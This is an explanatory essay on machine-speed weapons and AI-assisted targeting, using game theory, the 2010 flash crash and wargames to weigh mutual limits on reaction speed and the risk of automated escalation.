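# Machine-speed military decisions and the case for mutual limits on reaction speed

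## What does it mean for a weapon to act at machine speed?

Machine speed means detecting, deciding and acting too fast for a person to analyse each step. Some weapons have worked this way for decades. Engineers at Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Lab built the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defences, which fire at incoming missiles, rockets and aircraft. AI now also speeds up decisions that people used to make at their own pace, such as which vehicle or building to attack.

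Proponents of limits on reaction speed argue that speed that helps each side can endanger both. They also argue that neither side can safely slow down alone, so limits should bind both. Much of the public debate about machine-speed weapons concerns a different question, whether a machine may lawfully or decently kill.

### One engagement, step by step

Militaries break an attack into stages. The National Academies, which advise the US government, list them as "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess". In plainer terms, the steps are detect, identify, decide, fire and assess. The Academies expect better sensors and networks to help most by shortening this cycle, at least when friendly forces choose when the fighting starts.

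A sailor once had to watch a screen to detect a missile. A radar and a computer can now do this, and they can follow far more objects at once. Russia's S-400 air defence system can reportedly track more than 300. But the radar can limit how fast the computer detects a missile. Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001), in *Integrated Ship Defense*, describe the US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, which they helped to design. Its rotating radars scan a target only once every few seconds, and the software may need several scans to distinguish a real missile from sea clutter.

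Identification is harder. A person compares the track with flight plans, radio traffic and experience. Task & Purpose reported that the crew of the destroyer USS Carney, under fire in the Red Sea, had seconds to determine whether a missile was heading toward them. Machine identification is fast partly because it relies on so few facts. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on US warships, uses three measurements: whether the object is getting closer, whether its path will hit the ship, and how fast it is flying. The gun ignores anything outside a preset range of speeds. Longer-range systems often add an electronic query called "identification, friend or foe", but a correct reply can only confirm a friend, and the lack of a reply does not prove that the object is an enemy.

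The next step is the decision to fire, which Prengaman and colleagues say typically takes 15 seconds when made manually on a warship. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, allow "a few minutes" for proper deliberation. A machine needs far less time to compare the track with rules that officers have already approved. According to SIPRI, Britain's Rapier air defence system needed 6 seconds from detection to launch.

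The Ship Self-Defense System uses such rules. Officers assign a "doctrine statement" to each sector around the ship. One example authorises two missiles, with no further approval, against an unidentified radar track moving at 500 knots or more if it also meets a few other conditions. Officers who feel threatened can choose a "sensitive" setting, which fires sooner on weaker evidence. The designers required more certainty for more serious actions. They would tolerate one false alert to the operators every 24 hours, but a false automatic missile launch had to be 100 times rarer than a false recommendation to fire. (The actual rate for launches is classified.) So people still exercise judgement, but they do it before anyone knows what will approach the ship.

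Firing takes one button press, which a person or a machine can do. The interceptor then needs time to reach the target, and no computer can eliminate that delay. During assessment, a person or a radar checks whether the target is still coming, and if it is, the ship fires again.

That last step explains much of why militaries want speed. Suppose each shot stops a missile with probability *p*, and that one miss does not make the next more likely. The chance of stopping the missile in *M* attempts is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*. If *p* is 80 percent, a single shot lets one missile in five through, and three shots let through fewer than one in a hundred. Against a raid of *N* missiles the ship must stop every one, so its chance of escaping unhurt is the result for one missile raised to the power *N*. For four missiles, that chance is about 41 percent with one shot at each and 97 percent with three.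 Prengaman and colleagues conclude that a ship typically needs three attempts per missile, by interceptor, gun or decoy. Any time the crew spends deciding reduces the time left for those attempts.

### Three timelines

Active protection systems, which shield armoured vehicles from rockets and anti-tank missiles, have the shortest timeline. Sensors detect the projectile, a computer works out its speed and path, and a launcher fires something to destroy or deflect it. Leonardo DRS (2023), which markets the Israeli-developed Trophy system, says the radar also classifies the threat and the computer calculates where to intercept it and alerts the crew. If the projectile endangers the vehicle, Trophy launches its countermeasure without waiting for the crew to respond.

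An active protection system, which defends a vehicle against incoming missiles and rockets, has too little time to wait for a person to act. SIPRI reports that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it is fired from at least 400 metres away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond can stop a missile fired from within 10 metres. Against the common RPG-7 rocket-propelled grenade, the slower system needs 30 to 100 metres, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts*. All 17 designs in SIPRI's survey run the entire defensive sequence without a person. When SIPRI wrote, the United States had never formally fielded such a system. The US Army is now putting the Israeli-developed Iron Fist on Bradley fighting vehicles, as The War Zone's *Marine Amphibious Combat Vehicles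 To Get Missile-Swatting Active Protection Systems* reports.

A warship has more time to react. Aegis, the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers, compresses the time from detection to engagement "into seconds", according to *The shield of the fleet*, a US Navy article (Watermolen, 2025). Its radar finds the threat, and its software merges reports from several sensors into a single track. Operators choose a weapon, the computer calculates when and where to intercept, and the ship fires. In a mode called "auto-special", the system launches missiles on its own, though operators can abort, according to Klare's (2018) review of Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*. SIPRI found that the Navy reserves full automation for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

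A ship's radar may not detect a missile skimming the waves until it is about 10 nautical miles away, because the curve of the Earth hides it. A supersonic missile travelling half a nautical mile per second would then arrive in 20 seconds. If the crew spends 15 of those seconds deciding, the missile is 2.5 nautical miles away when the interceptor launches. An interceptor of equal speed would meet it 1.25 nautical miles from the ship, and if it missed, the crew would have 2.5 seconds left. If an automatic system launches after 6 seconds instead, as Rapier did, the two missiles meet 3.5 nautical miles from the ship, and a miss leaves 7 seconds to try again. Launching sooner moves the meeting point farther from the ship, but the ship still has only 20 seconds of warning.

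That example involves both decision speed, which is how fast a system chooses an action, and weapon speed, which is how fast the missile, drone or ship then travels. A sea-skimming missile flying at a third of the speed would give the crew a full minute, even if no one's software changed.

A weapon's speed alone does not determine how much time people have to decide, either. The Houthis, a militia in Yemen, have fired ballistic missiles at ships in the Red Sea at about five times the speed of sound. In Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, Commander Justin Smith of the destroyer USS Mason tells the CBS programme 60 Minutes that the crew could detect such a missile one to two minutes out, which left the captain 9 to 15 seconds to decide. These missiles fly faster than the sea-skimmer but give more warning, because they climb high enough for radar to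 detect them from far away. The 9 to 15 seconds are the captain's decision time, the interval between a warning or recommendation and the last moment a person can still change the response. Tracking and the interceptor's flight presumably take up most of the rest of the one to two minutes.

Patriot, the US Army's land-based defence against aircraft and missiles, also combines a radar, computer and launcher. Its crew can approve each launch or let the system fire under their supervision, depending on how close and how dangerous the threat is. When a Patriot battery shot down an allied Tornado jet in 2003, its operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, according to *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the US policy group ARI's proposal for a minimum delay.

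AI-assisted target selection works on a longer timescale. Software sifts satellite images, intercepted signals and other intelligence and proposes targets for people to approve. US forces have reportedly used one such system, Maven, to generate targets in Iran. Once software has shortened the search, the few minutes that Altmann and Sauer allow for human deliberation can become a large share of the remaining time, which makes them the obvious next thing to cut. A commander may have good reasons to hurry, such as striking before a mobile launcher drives off or before a rival acts, but still has more choice about timing than someone defending against a missile 20 seconds away.

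| System | Typical time available | What a faster computer shortens | What physics fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active protection on a vehicle | Fractions of a second at close range | Classifying the projectile and timing the shot | The projectile's flight and the interceptor's travel |
| Air defence on a ship or in a battery | From under 20 seconds to about 2 minutes | Identifying the threat and deciding to fire | The radar horizon, the missile's speed and the interceptor's flight |
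| AI-assisted target selection | Minutes or more | Searching the intelligence and proposing targets | The weapon's journey to the target; if the target can move, how soon it can leave |

ARI bases its proposal on this difference. It exempts systems that stop projectiles in flight, since the projectile's flight time limits how long they have to act, and applies its delay to lethal decisions about people, vehicles and ships where time is not critical. Any workable limit on speed probably needs a similar distinction, because a one-second delay would in many cases leave Trophy unable to intercept a projectile in time.

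### Who can still intervene

A weapon with a person "in the loop" cannot attack until someone approves. With a person "on the loop," it attacks unless someone stops it. With people "out of the loop," nobody can approve or stop the attack.

The Super aEgis II, a gun turret for guarding borders and bases, offers all three modes. Its South Korean maker, DODAAM, designed it to run the whole sequence by itself. SIPRI reports that prospective buyers worried about mistakes, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password and give the order to shoot, and another in which an operator supervises. By DODAAM's account, every user at the time had chosen the password mode, which is fast enough when the target is a person walking towards a fence.

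The labels can mislead when time is short. A tank's active protection system fires within milliseconds, too fast for the crew to stop an individual shot. The crew is therefore out of the loop for any single engagement, even though it can switch the system off, which sounds like being on the loop.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, emphasises the period after deployment when the weapon can apply force without anyone's direct approval. Phalanx and Trophy are both autonomous by that definition. Altmann and Sauer prefer to call such systems automatic, because the systems repeat pre-programmed actions within tight limits, in fairly predictable surroundings, and against objects rather than people. They reserve "autonomous" for systems that would operate for long periods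 in open and changing surroundings, attack many kinds of target, including individuals, and perhaps learn during operation.

Altmann and Sauer admit that the boundary is blurred, citing a defence that automatically fires back at the source of an attack. Trophy already calculates the shooter's position and reports it to the crew. With only a small technical change, it could pass that position to a gun instead, and the system would then be aiming at a person.

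Two more dramatic terms forecast a kind of war, not yet fought, in which this delegation has spread everywhere. In *It is time to negotiate global treaties on artificial intelligence*, John R. Allen, a retired US Marine general, recounts that he and the technology entrepreneur Amir Husain coined "hyperwar" for fast, highly autonomous conflict in which people may no longer take part in individual decisions. "Battlefield singularity" comes from Chinese military writers, who used it for the point at which combat moves faster than people can think. The American analyst Elsa Kania popularised the phrase in English with a 2017 report of that title.

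### Two kinds of stability

Whether speed endangers both sides depends on how it changes their incentives, which strategists have had terms for since the Cold War. Altmann and Sauer take their definitions of these terms from a 1985 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised the US Congress. The office wrote that arms-race stability concerns "the effect of planned deployments on the scope and pace of the arms race". A deployment is destabilising if the other side is likely to respond to it, and that response is likely to lead the first side to make an even larger deployment.

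Crisis stability is the degree to which each side's forces "reduce incentives to initiate the use of nuclear weapons" in a crisis. The Office singled out weapons that encourage a government to "attack quickly before there is much time to collect reliable information". Altmann and Sauer apply the idea to conventional war, where it means neither side gains by striking first or in haste.

A weapon can improve crisis stability and still encourage an arms race. The ship that has three shots at each missile has a 97 percent chance of surviving a raid of four, so its captain has less reason to bomb the launch sites at the first sign of trouble. But an enemy who fires 40 missiles instead of four cuts that chance to about 73 percent, even if the ship still gets three shots at each. The enemy therefore has a reason to buy more missiles, and the ship's navy then has a reason to buy faster defences.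 Swarms of autonomous attack drones could both weaken crisis stability and encourage an arms race. Altmann and Sauer expect them to be cheap, easy to copy and hard to defend against, which would push rivals to build their own and, in a crisis, reward whichever side launched first.

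## Why do rivals speed up if both would be safer slower?

Drone swarms that give an advantage to whichever side launches first would leave both sides less safe, yet each side has a reason to build them. A simple game shows why. States A and B each choose whether their forces react at machine speed ("fast") or at a human pace ("slow"). The numbers are illustrative, higher is better, and A's result comes first.

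| | B slow | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A slow** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B stays slow, A gets 3 by staying slow and 4 by speeding up. If B speeds up, A gets 1 by staying slow and 2 by speeding up. A does better by speeding up in either case, and so does B, so both speed up and get 2 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Explaining to the two governments that they would be safer slower would change nothing, because they can know this and still speed up.

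Now suppose that speeding up against a slow rival is worth less. Perhaps the fast side wins the first clash, but its systems also hit things that nobody meant to attack, or the rival survives and hits back. Lower the 4 to 2.5:

| | B slow | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A slow** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **A fast** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

A still prefers to be fast if B is fast, but if B is slow, A now prefers to stay slow. Both-slow and both-fast are each an equilibrium, since neither state gains by changing course alone. This is an assurance game, in which doubt about a rival's restraint can lead a state to speed up. If A thinks B will stay slow with probability *p*, staying slow is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and speeding up is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Staying slow is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. A government that is 60 percent sure of its rival's restraint should therefore speed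 up, even though its preferred outcome is for both to stay slow.

The required confidence rises if being the slow side is a disaster. If the 1 is replaced with a 0, A must be more than 80 percent sure. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) similarly predicts that risky automation will look more attractive to a nuclear power the more it fears losing its ability to retaliate.

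The case for a mutual limit depends on which game the states are in. In the assurance game, they mainly need reason to believe each other. A public agreement might be enough, since neither wants to be the first to break it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each gains a point by breaking the agreement, so the expected penalty for cheating must exceed one point. That requires a way to detect cheating, which is hard when the cheating is a change in software.

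The two states may also gain different amounts by speeding up alone. If A would get 4 and B only 2.5, A speeds up whatever B does, and B has to follow. A limit therefore has to satisfy whichever state values speed more. B may even speed up because it wrongly believes that A would get 4.

### How long restraint can last

Rivals face this choice repeatedly, so even in the prisoner's dilemma they may hold back today for fear of what the other will do tomorrow. Suppose each state stays slow until the other speeds up, and then goes fast for good. A cheat gains 4 − 3 = 1 now, but gets 2 instead of 3 in every later round. Let *w* be the weight that a state puts on the next round compared with this one. Staying slow is then worth 3/(1 − *w*) in total, and cheating is worth 4 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*). Restraint pays if

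*w* ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 0.5.

A state that cares at least half as much about the next round as about this one can keep its word without a court to enforce it.

War can change the result of this calculation, because the weight *w* has to include the chance that there will be a next round against a rival who can still respond. A state might put a weight of 0.9 on the future in peacetime. If it then sees an even chance that the first exchange of fire will settle the war, its weight falls to 0.45, and cheating becomes the better choice. The prize for winning may also grow, and if it goes from 4 to 8, the weight needed for restraint rises from 0.5 to about 0.83. The calculation also assumes that each side sees at once what the other has done.

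A limit on reaction speed could hold through years of peace and fail on the first day of fighting, especially if both sides keep fast software ready but switched off. It might still be worth having during the crisis before a war, when a mistaken shot could start the fighting.

### What American officials say

Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, set out an influential version of the American position in a speech to a Washington think tank in December 2015 (*Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*). He said that only people should decide when to use lethal force, but that against attacks at machine speed "we want to have a machine that can protect us". He gave the example of Israel's Iron Dome, which calculates where incoming rockets will land and ignores those heading for empty ground. He also guessed that authoritarian governments, which distrust their own people,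 would "naturally gravitate" towards full automation.

In March 2016, Work repeated the promise that the United States would delegate authority to machines only for "things that go faster than human reaction time", such as cyber or electronic warfare, according to the Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*. At the same event, he added that America might face a competitor more willing to delegate, and would then have to decide how best to compete. Restraint that lasts only as long as the rival's is better modelled as an assurance game, or as a prisoner's dilemma that both sides expect to keep playing, because in a one-off prisoner's dilemma a state would speed up whatever its rival did.

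In 2022, after he had left government, Work argued that every competitor had an interest in avoiding systems that could themselves order a pre-emptive or retaliatory strike. He suggested arms control talks about them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Could Intensify Wars; US Backs Limits*. If he was right, both sides staying slow is an equilibrium for those systems at least, because neither would gain by speeding up alone.

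American policy in 2026 sounds much more like the prisoner's dilemma. In January the US Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, adopted a strategy to become an "AI-first" force. Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and "therefore speed wins". He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning roughly AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend.

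Most of the strategy concerns how quickly the military adopts AI, not how quickly a weapon reacts. Hegseth wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and a board that meets monthly and can waive rules that hinder this. Officers who receive a new model within a month can still take an hour to decide on each target. But one of his seven flagship projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution" (carrying out the attack). That could reduce decision time directly.

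In the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence*, some American military scholars argue that battlefield advantage shifts towards forces that can coordinate on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace "at computational speed".

### What Chinese writers say

Chinese military writers disagree among themselves. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) surveys 52 articles published between October 2017 and December 2020 in outlets affiliated with the Communist Party, the government or the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Many of the writers use the American "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act) and expect AI to speed up all of it. Some expect decisions to take milliseconds instead of seconds. Some also think this will favour striking first, which one writer calls the "eternal winning mechanism" of war.

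Yet most of the writers want people to remain in command, especially of strategy, while giving machines more freedom in combat. A minority expect machines to replace people completely because war will become too fast and complex. One writer calls total machine autonomy a disaster for the human race. Another wants a major power to go first and promise not to develop highly automated weapons or use them offensively. A rival would exploit that promise in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the assurance game the promise could persuade the rival to stay slow. Pollpeter and Kerrigan warn that the articles may not represent official policy, and conclude that the PLA had not yet settled on a doctrine.

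The PLA has since insisted on human command more often. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, for articles that give a human commander the final say over AI. The number rose 3.4-fold, from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while articles on AI in general rose 2.6-fold. Because the newspaper prints only what the military authorises, these keyword counts show what the PLA is willing to commit to in public, but reveal little about how its weapons work or what its officers believe.

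Lim also suspects that China has a motive for automation that has little to do with the United States. Xi Jinping has removed most of his top commanders and may hope that AI can make up for officers he does not trust. Work made a similar guess in 2015. If Lim is right, a promise of American restraint would remove only part of China's reason to automate.

More recent Chinese writing and research lean towards speed. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wants algorithms to produce the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time, according to a report on the Ukrainian site InternetUA about his article in *China Military Science* (Syzov, 2026). A team linked to the PLA has also tested an AI assistant for battalion commanders in a simulated amphibious landing. The assistant made the OODA loop 43 percent faster, according to La República's *China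 prueba una IA militar que toma decisiones en combate más rápido* (2026). In one episode it flagged that the commander knew nothing about the enemy's reserves, and within seconds it assigned scouts to find them. Its developers admit that it relies heavily on past data and may struggle in unprecedented situations.

Each side treats the other's progress as a reason to hurry. Work justified his programme partly by citing Chinese investment in robotics. After the United States and Israel used AI in their campaign against Iran, a *PLA Daily* commentary called it a turning point and urged the PLA to adopt AI faster, as Liu reports in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*. In July 2026 Xi told the Politburo that the armed forces should make more use of "unmanned intelligent technologies", according to Varma's *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (2026). These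 statements don't show which game the two states are in, because a government that wants an edge and one that only fears being slower would both say that they must hurry.

### A race among traders

The closest formal model of such a race comes from finance. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York that both track the same index of 500 large American companies. Their prices moved together over a few minutes, but in data from 2005 to 2011 the connection almost disappeared over intervals of a millisecond. When the price jumped in one market, the price in the other was briefly out of date, and whoever traded at the old price first could make a nearly riskless profit.

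Traders paid heavily to be first. One company spent about $300 million on a cable between Chicago and New York to cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. The typical trading opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 by 2011. Competition had raised the speed a trader needed to profit from an opportunity, but the typical profit from each one hardly changed.

Traders race because exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a dealer offers to sell a share at $100, and news then makes it worth $101. The dealer rushes to cancel the offer while nine other traders rush to accept it. If all ten are equally fast, the dealer wins the race one time in ten and otherwise loses a dollar. Doubling everyone's speed changes neither those odds nor the size of the loss, which depends on the news. Dealers recover their losses by giving ordinary investors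 worse prices.

Budish and his co-authors propose that exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then process them together in an auction at a single price. A trader who is one millisecond faster than the dealer would benefit only if the news came in the last millisecond of the interval, which happens about 1 percent of the time. Otherwise the dealer can cancel before the auction. If several traders catch an outdated offer in the same batch, they have to outbid one another, which pushes the price up towards $101 and eliminates the profit.

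War resembles this market in one important way: if both sides halve their reaction times, one of them will still be first. But every trade has to pass through an exchange, which can therefore impose the batch rule on everybody. Nobody stands between two militaries and holds their missiles until the interval ends. Each side would have to slow itself down and trust the other to do the same, which is the original problem over again. (Even exchanges may resist the rule. They earn money by selling faster access, and Budish takes up competition between them in his slides for the NBER, an American economic research organisation.)

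The comparison with trading fails in other ways too. Traders in the same batch can compete on price instead of speed, but two missiles launched in the same second both arrive. A navy that loses a race might lose its fleet, while a trader loses a little money and tries again moments later. Speed is also more useful in missile defence, where it can save a ship's crew, than in trading, where the race produces almost nothing of value.

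A required minimum delay between a machine's recommendation and the action would give people time to catch a mistake, but unlike a batch auction, it would leave much of the incentive to be quick. If both sides must wait 60 seconds, the side whose machine makes its recommendation first still acts first.

### When speed might prevent a war

Both games assume that two slow rivals are better off than two fast ones. If both being fast were worth 3.5 to each state instead of 2, both should speed up, and an agreement to stay slow would leave them worse off. Work's case for new technology in 2015 was partly of this kind. He wanted "deterrence by denial", which means convincing an enemy that an attack would fail. An article from NDU Press (2016), the publisher of the US National Defense University, similarly argues that machines that learn could give American leaders more options in a crisis and make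 it cheaper to stop missiles than to fire them.

This argument is strongest for defences such as the ship that gets three shots at each missile, because they protect one side without threatening the other's forces. It is weaker if deterrence depends on being faster than the enemy. The same article concedes that Russian and Chinese investment could make any American advantage temporary, and Work told his audience not to count on a lasting one.

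Speed might also shorten a war. An army that destroys the enemy's artillery in an hour instead of a week spares the people those guns would have hit. But that takes a large advantage over the enemy, and two equally fast armies may get the risks of speed without the quick victory. Governments could also be tempted to start a war if they expect it to be cheap. Some of the Chinese writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey expect low-cost robots to make war more likely for this reason, though others think AI-enabled war would be so destructive that states would act to restrain it.

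Finally, Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation can give leaders more time to decide by processing warnings and passing on orders more quickly. A radar that identifies a missile ten seconds sooner gives the captain ten more seconds to think, provided the navy does not use them to fire earlier. This suggests, as ARI's exemption for missile defences does, that a limit should apply to decisions to attack, where one side's haste gives the other a reason to hurry.

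## How could automated systems escalate a clash that nobody ordered?

In a flash war, automated systems react to each other and escalate the fighting before people can intervene, even if neither government wants a war. No known war has started this way, so the evidence comes from civilian markets and wargames.

### Two swarms in a crisis

Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms of autonomous drones close together during a severe political crisis, when each government thinks war could break out. The software controlling one swarm detects what looks like an attack. It could be a false alarm caused by a glint of sunlight that resembles a rocket's flame, an unexpected movement by the other swarm, or a malfunctioning component. But if the attack is real, the drones may have less than a second left, so the software has to dodge or fire without waiting for confirmation.

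Suppose the first swarm's software mistakes a reflection for a threat and fires. The second swarm is now under real attack, and its software fires back, as its officers intended. The first swarm's sensors then detect real incoming fire. From then on, the signals on both sides are accurate, and an operator watching the fight could not tell that it began with a reflection. Evasive turns can cause trouble too, because the other swarm's software registers them as unexpected moves.

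People have caught errors like this before. American and Soviet warning systems several times reported nuclear attacks that weren't happening, for reasons ranging from sunlight reflecting off clouds to training tapes loaded by accident. Each time, Altmann and Sauer write, people double-checked and held back. They had time to do so because ballistic missiles would have taken 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers several hours. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, Moscow and Washington also had a hotline. If two swarms were a few hundred metres apart, commanders would have no time to call each other.

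A military can't rely on testing to find such problems, because it can test its swarm only against a guess at the rival's software. Altmann and Sauer argue that nobody could foresee every outcome anyway. They add that the danger arises only when both sides have such weapons, because an enemy without them cannot respond at machine speed.

The same swarms could also tempt a government to attack on purpose. They give an advantage to whichever side launches first, and they put no pilots at risk, which Altmann and Sauer say lowers the political risk of using force. That temptation probably also makes accidents more likely. Officers who know that their rival would gain by striking first have a reason to treat an ambiguous signal as an attack and to set their own systems to fire on weaker evidence.

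### When a clash grows and when it dies out

A simple model with invented numbers shows why those settings matter. Suppose each response is 1.1 times as strong as the one before and takes half a second. If a commander needs a minute to grasp the situation, 120 responses will have happened by then, and the last will be 1.1^120, or about 93,000, times as strong as the first shot.

If each response is only 0.9 times as strong as the last, the exchange ends by itself before the commander has understood that it began. After a minute, the intensity has dropped to about three millionths of its starting level. The whole exchange, including the first shot, adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times that shot.

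A clash therefore grows only if the factor is above 1, and the speed of the responses determines whether anyone has time to stop it. With a factor of 1.1 and five minutes per response, the same 120 responses would take ten hours, so the two governments could talk long before the end. With a factor of 0.9, faster reactions would only end the clash sooner.

The average number of shots fired in reply to each shot depends partly on choices that officers make in advance. Suppose 11 enemy drones can detect each shot, and each drone has a 10 percent chance of firing back. Each shot then draws 1.1 shots in reply on average, so the clash can grow. If officers choose a less sensitive setting that lowers the chance to 8 percent, the average falls to 0.88 and the clash tends to die out.

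Whether a false shot escalates also depends on chance. If the drones fire independently, there is about a 31 percent chance that none of the 11 responds to the first shot. Counting later rounds, the firing dies out about 81 percent of the time, even though each shot triggers an average of 1.1 more. Over ten false shots, the chance that at least one starts a growing exchange is about 88 percent, but officers who have seen only a few harmless incidents might conclude that their settings are safe.

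### A textbook for $23.7 million

Spirals like this have already happened between programs that set prices. Altmann and Sauer recount that in April 2011 an out-of-print biology textbook reached $23.7 million on Amazon because two sellers' pricing programs were reacting to each other. Very simple rules can produce this. Suppose one program always sets its price 1 percent below the other's, and the other sets its price 25 percent above the first's. Each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, so a $50 book passes $23.7 million after 62 rounds.

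The price rises even though one program always undercuts the other, because the two factors multiplied together are greater than one. The same would be true of two armed forces. If one answers each attack with 25 percent more force than it received, the other can stop the escalation on its own only by answering with no more than 80 percent of the force it received. One-sided restraint can work, but it takes more restraint when the rival is more aggressive.

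The textbook's price climbed for weeks, and nobody had bought the book by the time one of the sellers stepped in. Although the factor was above 1, people had plenty of time to intervene.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff at the two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, reconstructs the events.

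Traders were already nervous about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These were E-minis, the Chicago contract in the pair that Budish and his co-authors studied. The company had set the program to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. The company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using some manual trading and programs that considered price and time.

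High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts, and they soon began reselling them. That raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), an economics blog post, attributes the crash to this loop. In a rough calculation, if each contract the program sells leads to 12 contracts of trading within a minute, the program then sells 9% of that volume, or 1.08 contracts, for every one it has just sold, and its selling speeds up. If each leads to only 10, the program sells 0.9 contracts and its selling slows down.

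The high-frequency traders could pass contracts around but could not hold many of them. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used records of every trade to show that they and the market's other short-term traders never held more than 6,000 contracts between them. The price fell about 3 percent in four minutes. Then, in 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Buy orders fell to less than 1 percent of that morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 percent.

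At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that this safeguard triggers when a chain of waiting orders would push the price outside a preset range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points either way. During the pause traders can place, change or cancel orders, but no trade goes through. An auction then sets a new starting price. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to rise.

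The fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising, so the pause stopped the spiral without stopping the selling that started it. Five seconds is hardly enough for a person to analyse a market crash, so the pause probably worked mostly by letting buy orders build up, much as the batch auctions Budish proposes would.

Pauses also did damage that afternoon. Many firms that traded shares had set their own systems to stop if prices moved too far. This was prudent for each firm, but so many buyers disappeared at once that the remaining orders were filled at absurd prices. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent away from earlier levels, some at a penny a share and others at $100,000. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, points out that its contract stopped falling at the moment of the pause while the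 stock market kept falling. The company was praising its own safeguard, but the regulators' staff also concluded that the pause had worked. Altmann and Sauer credit circuit breakers set up by the authorities, but the market-wide circuit breakers never triggered that day.

After a firm's system stopped, its staff had to decide whether to restart it. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms withdrew, and others traded by hand but could not keep up with nearly ten times the usual volume. Buyers and sellers came back once they had had time to check their data, and by about 3:00 p.m. most prices were normal again.

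The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* treats the crash as a warning that human intervention can make escalation worse. That fits the first few minutes, when frightened people withdrew from the market, but leaves out the next ten, when people who had time to check helped it recover.

Kirilenko and colleagues also found that high-frequency traders' buying and selling followed price movements in the same way on the day of the crash as on the three days before it. The same behavior had been uneventful on those earlier days, so a good safety record in calm conditions is weak evidence that a system will be safe in a crisis. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly warns that individually well-tested weapons systems could still cause a catastrophe when several operate together.

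### What happened in the wargames

RAND, an American research organisation, explored this question in a wargame described in its report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the scenario, China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all sides had AI and autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the designers wanted to know whether machine-speed decisions could lead to machine-speed escalation.

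In this game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody had intended, and Wong says the players could not manage it. The fighting spread until it killed people, and Wong recalls that "it was a different game after that". The designers had wondered whether robots might simply destroy one another without anyone caring.

Players also changed how autonomous their systems were in order to show resolve. Giving a machine more freedom can work as a threat because the rival knows nobody will be there to hold the machine back. It also removes the person who might have caught a mistake. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals between rivals, especially signals meant to reduce tension. A captain who holds fire after taking a hit may be giving the other side a chance to stop, but a system that measures only a target's speed and direction cannot detect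 that.

RAND calls the study exploratory. One game can show that an outcome is possible, but not how likely it is or whether the same players would have escalated with slower weapons. The result also depends on the designers' assumptions about how the machines would behave.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, used a stronger design, a randomised trial, to study a different question. For *Algorithmic Stability*, it ran a series of crisis games in early 2023 with people who had at least ten years' experience in national security. It varied how much the players knew about a rival's use of AI. Such a trial can show how people respond to uncertainty about a rival's machines, but not how two sides' machines would respond to each other. Wargames with AI models as the players, such as the one described in League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come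 From?* (2026), also mainly test how the players choose, not how fast their weapons react.

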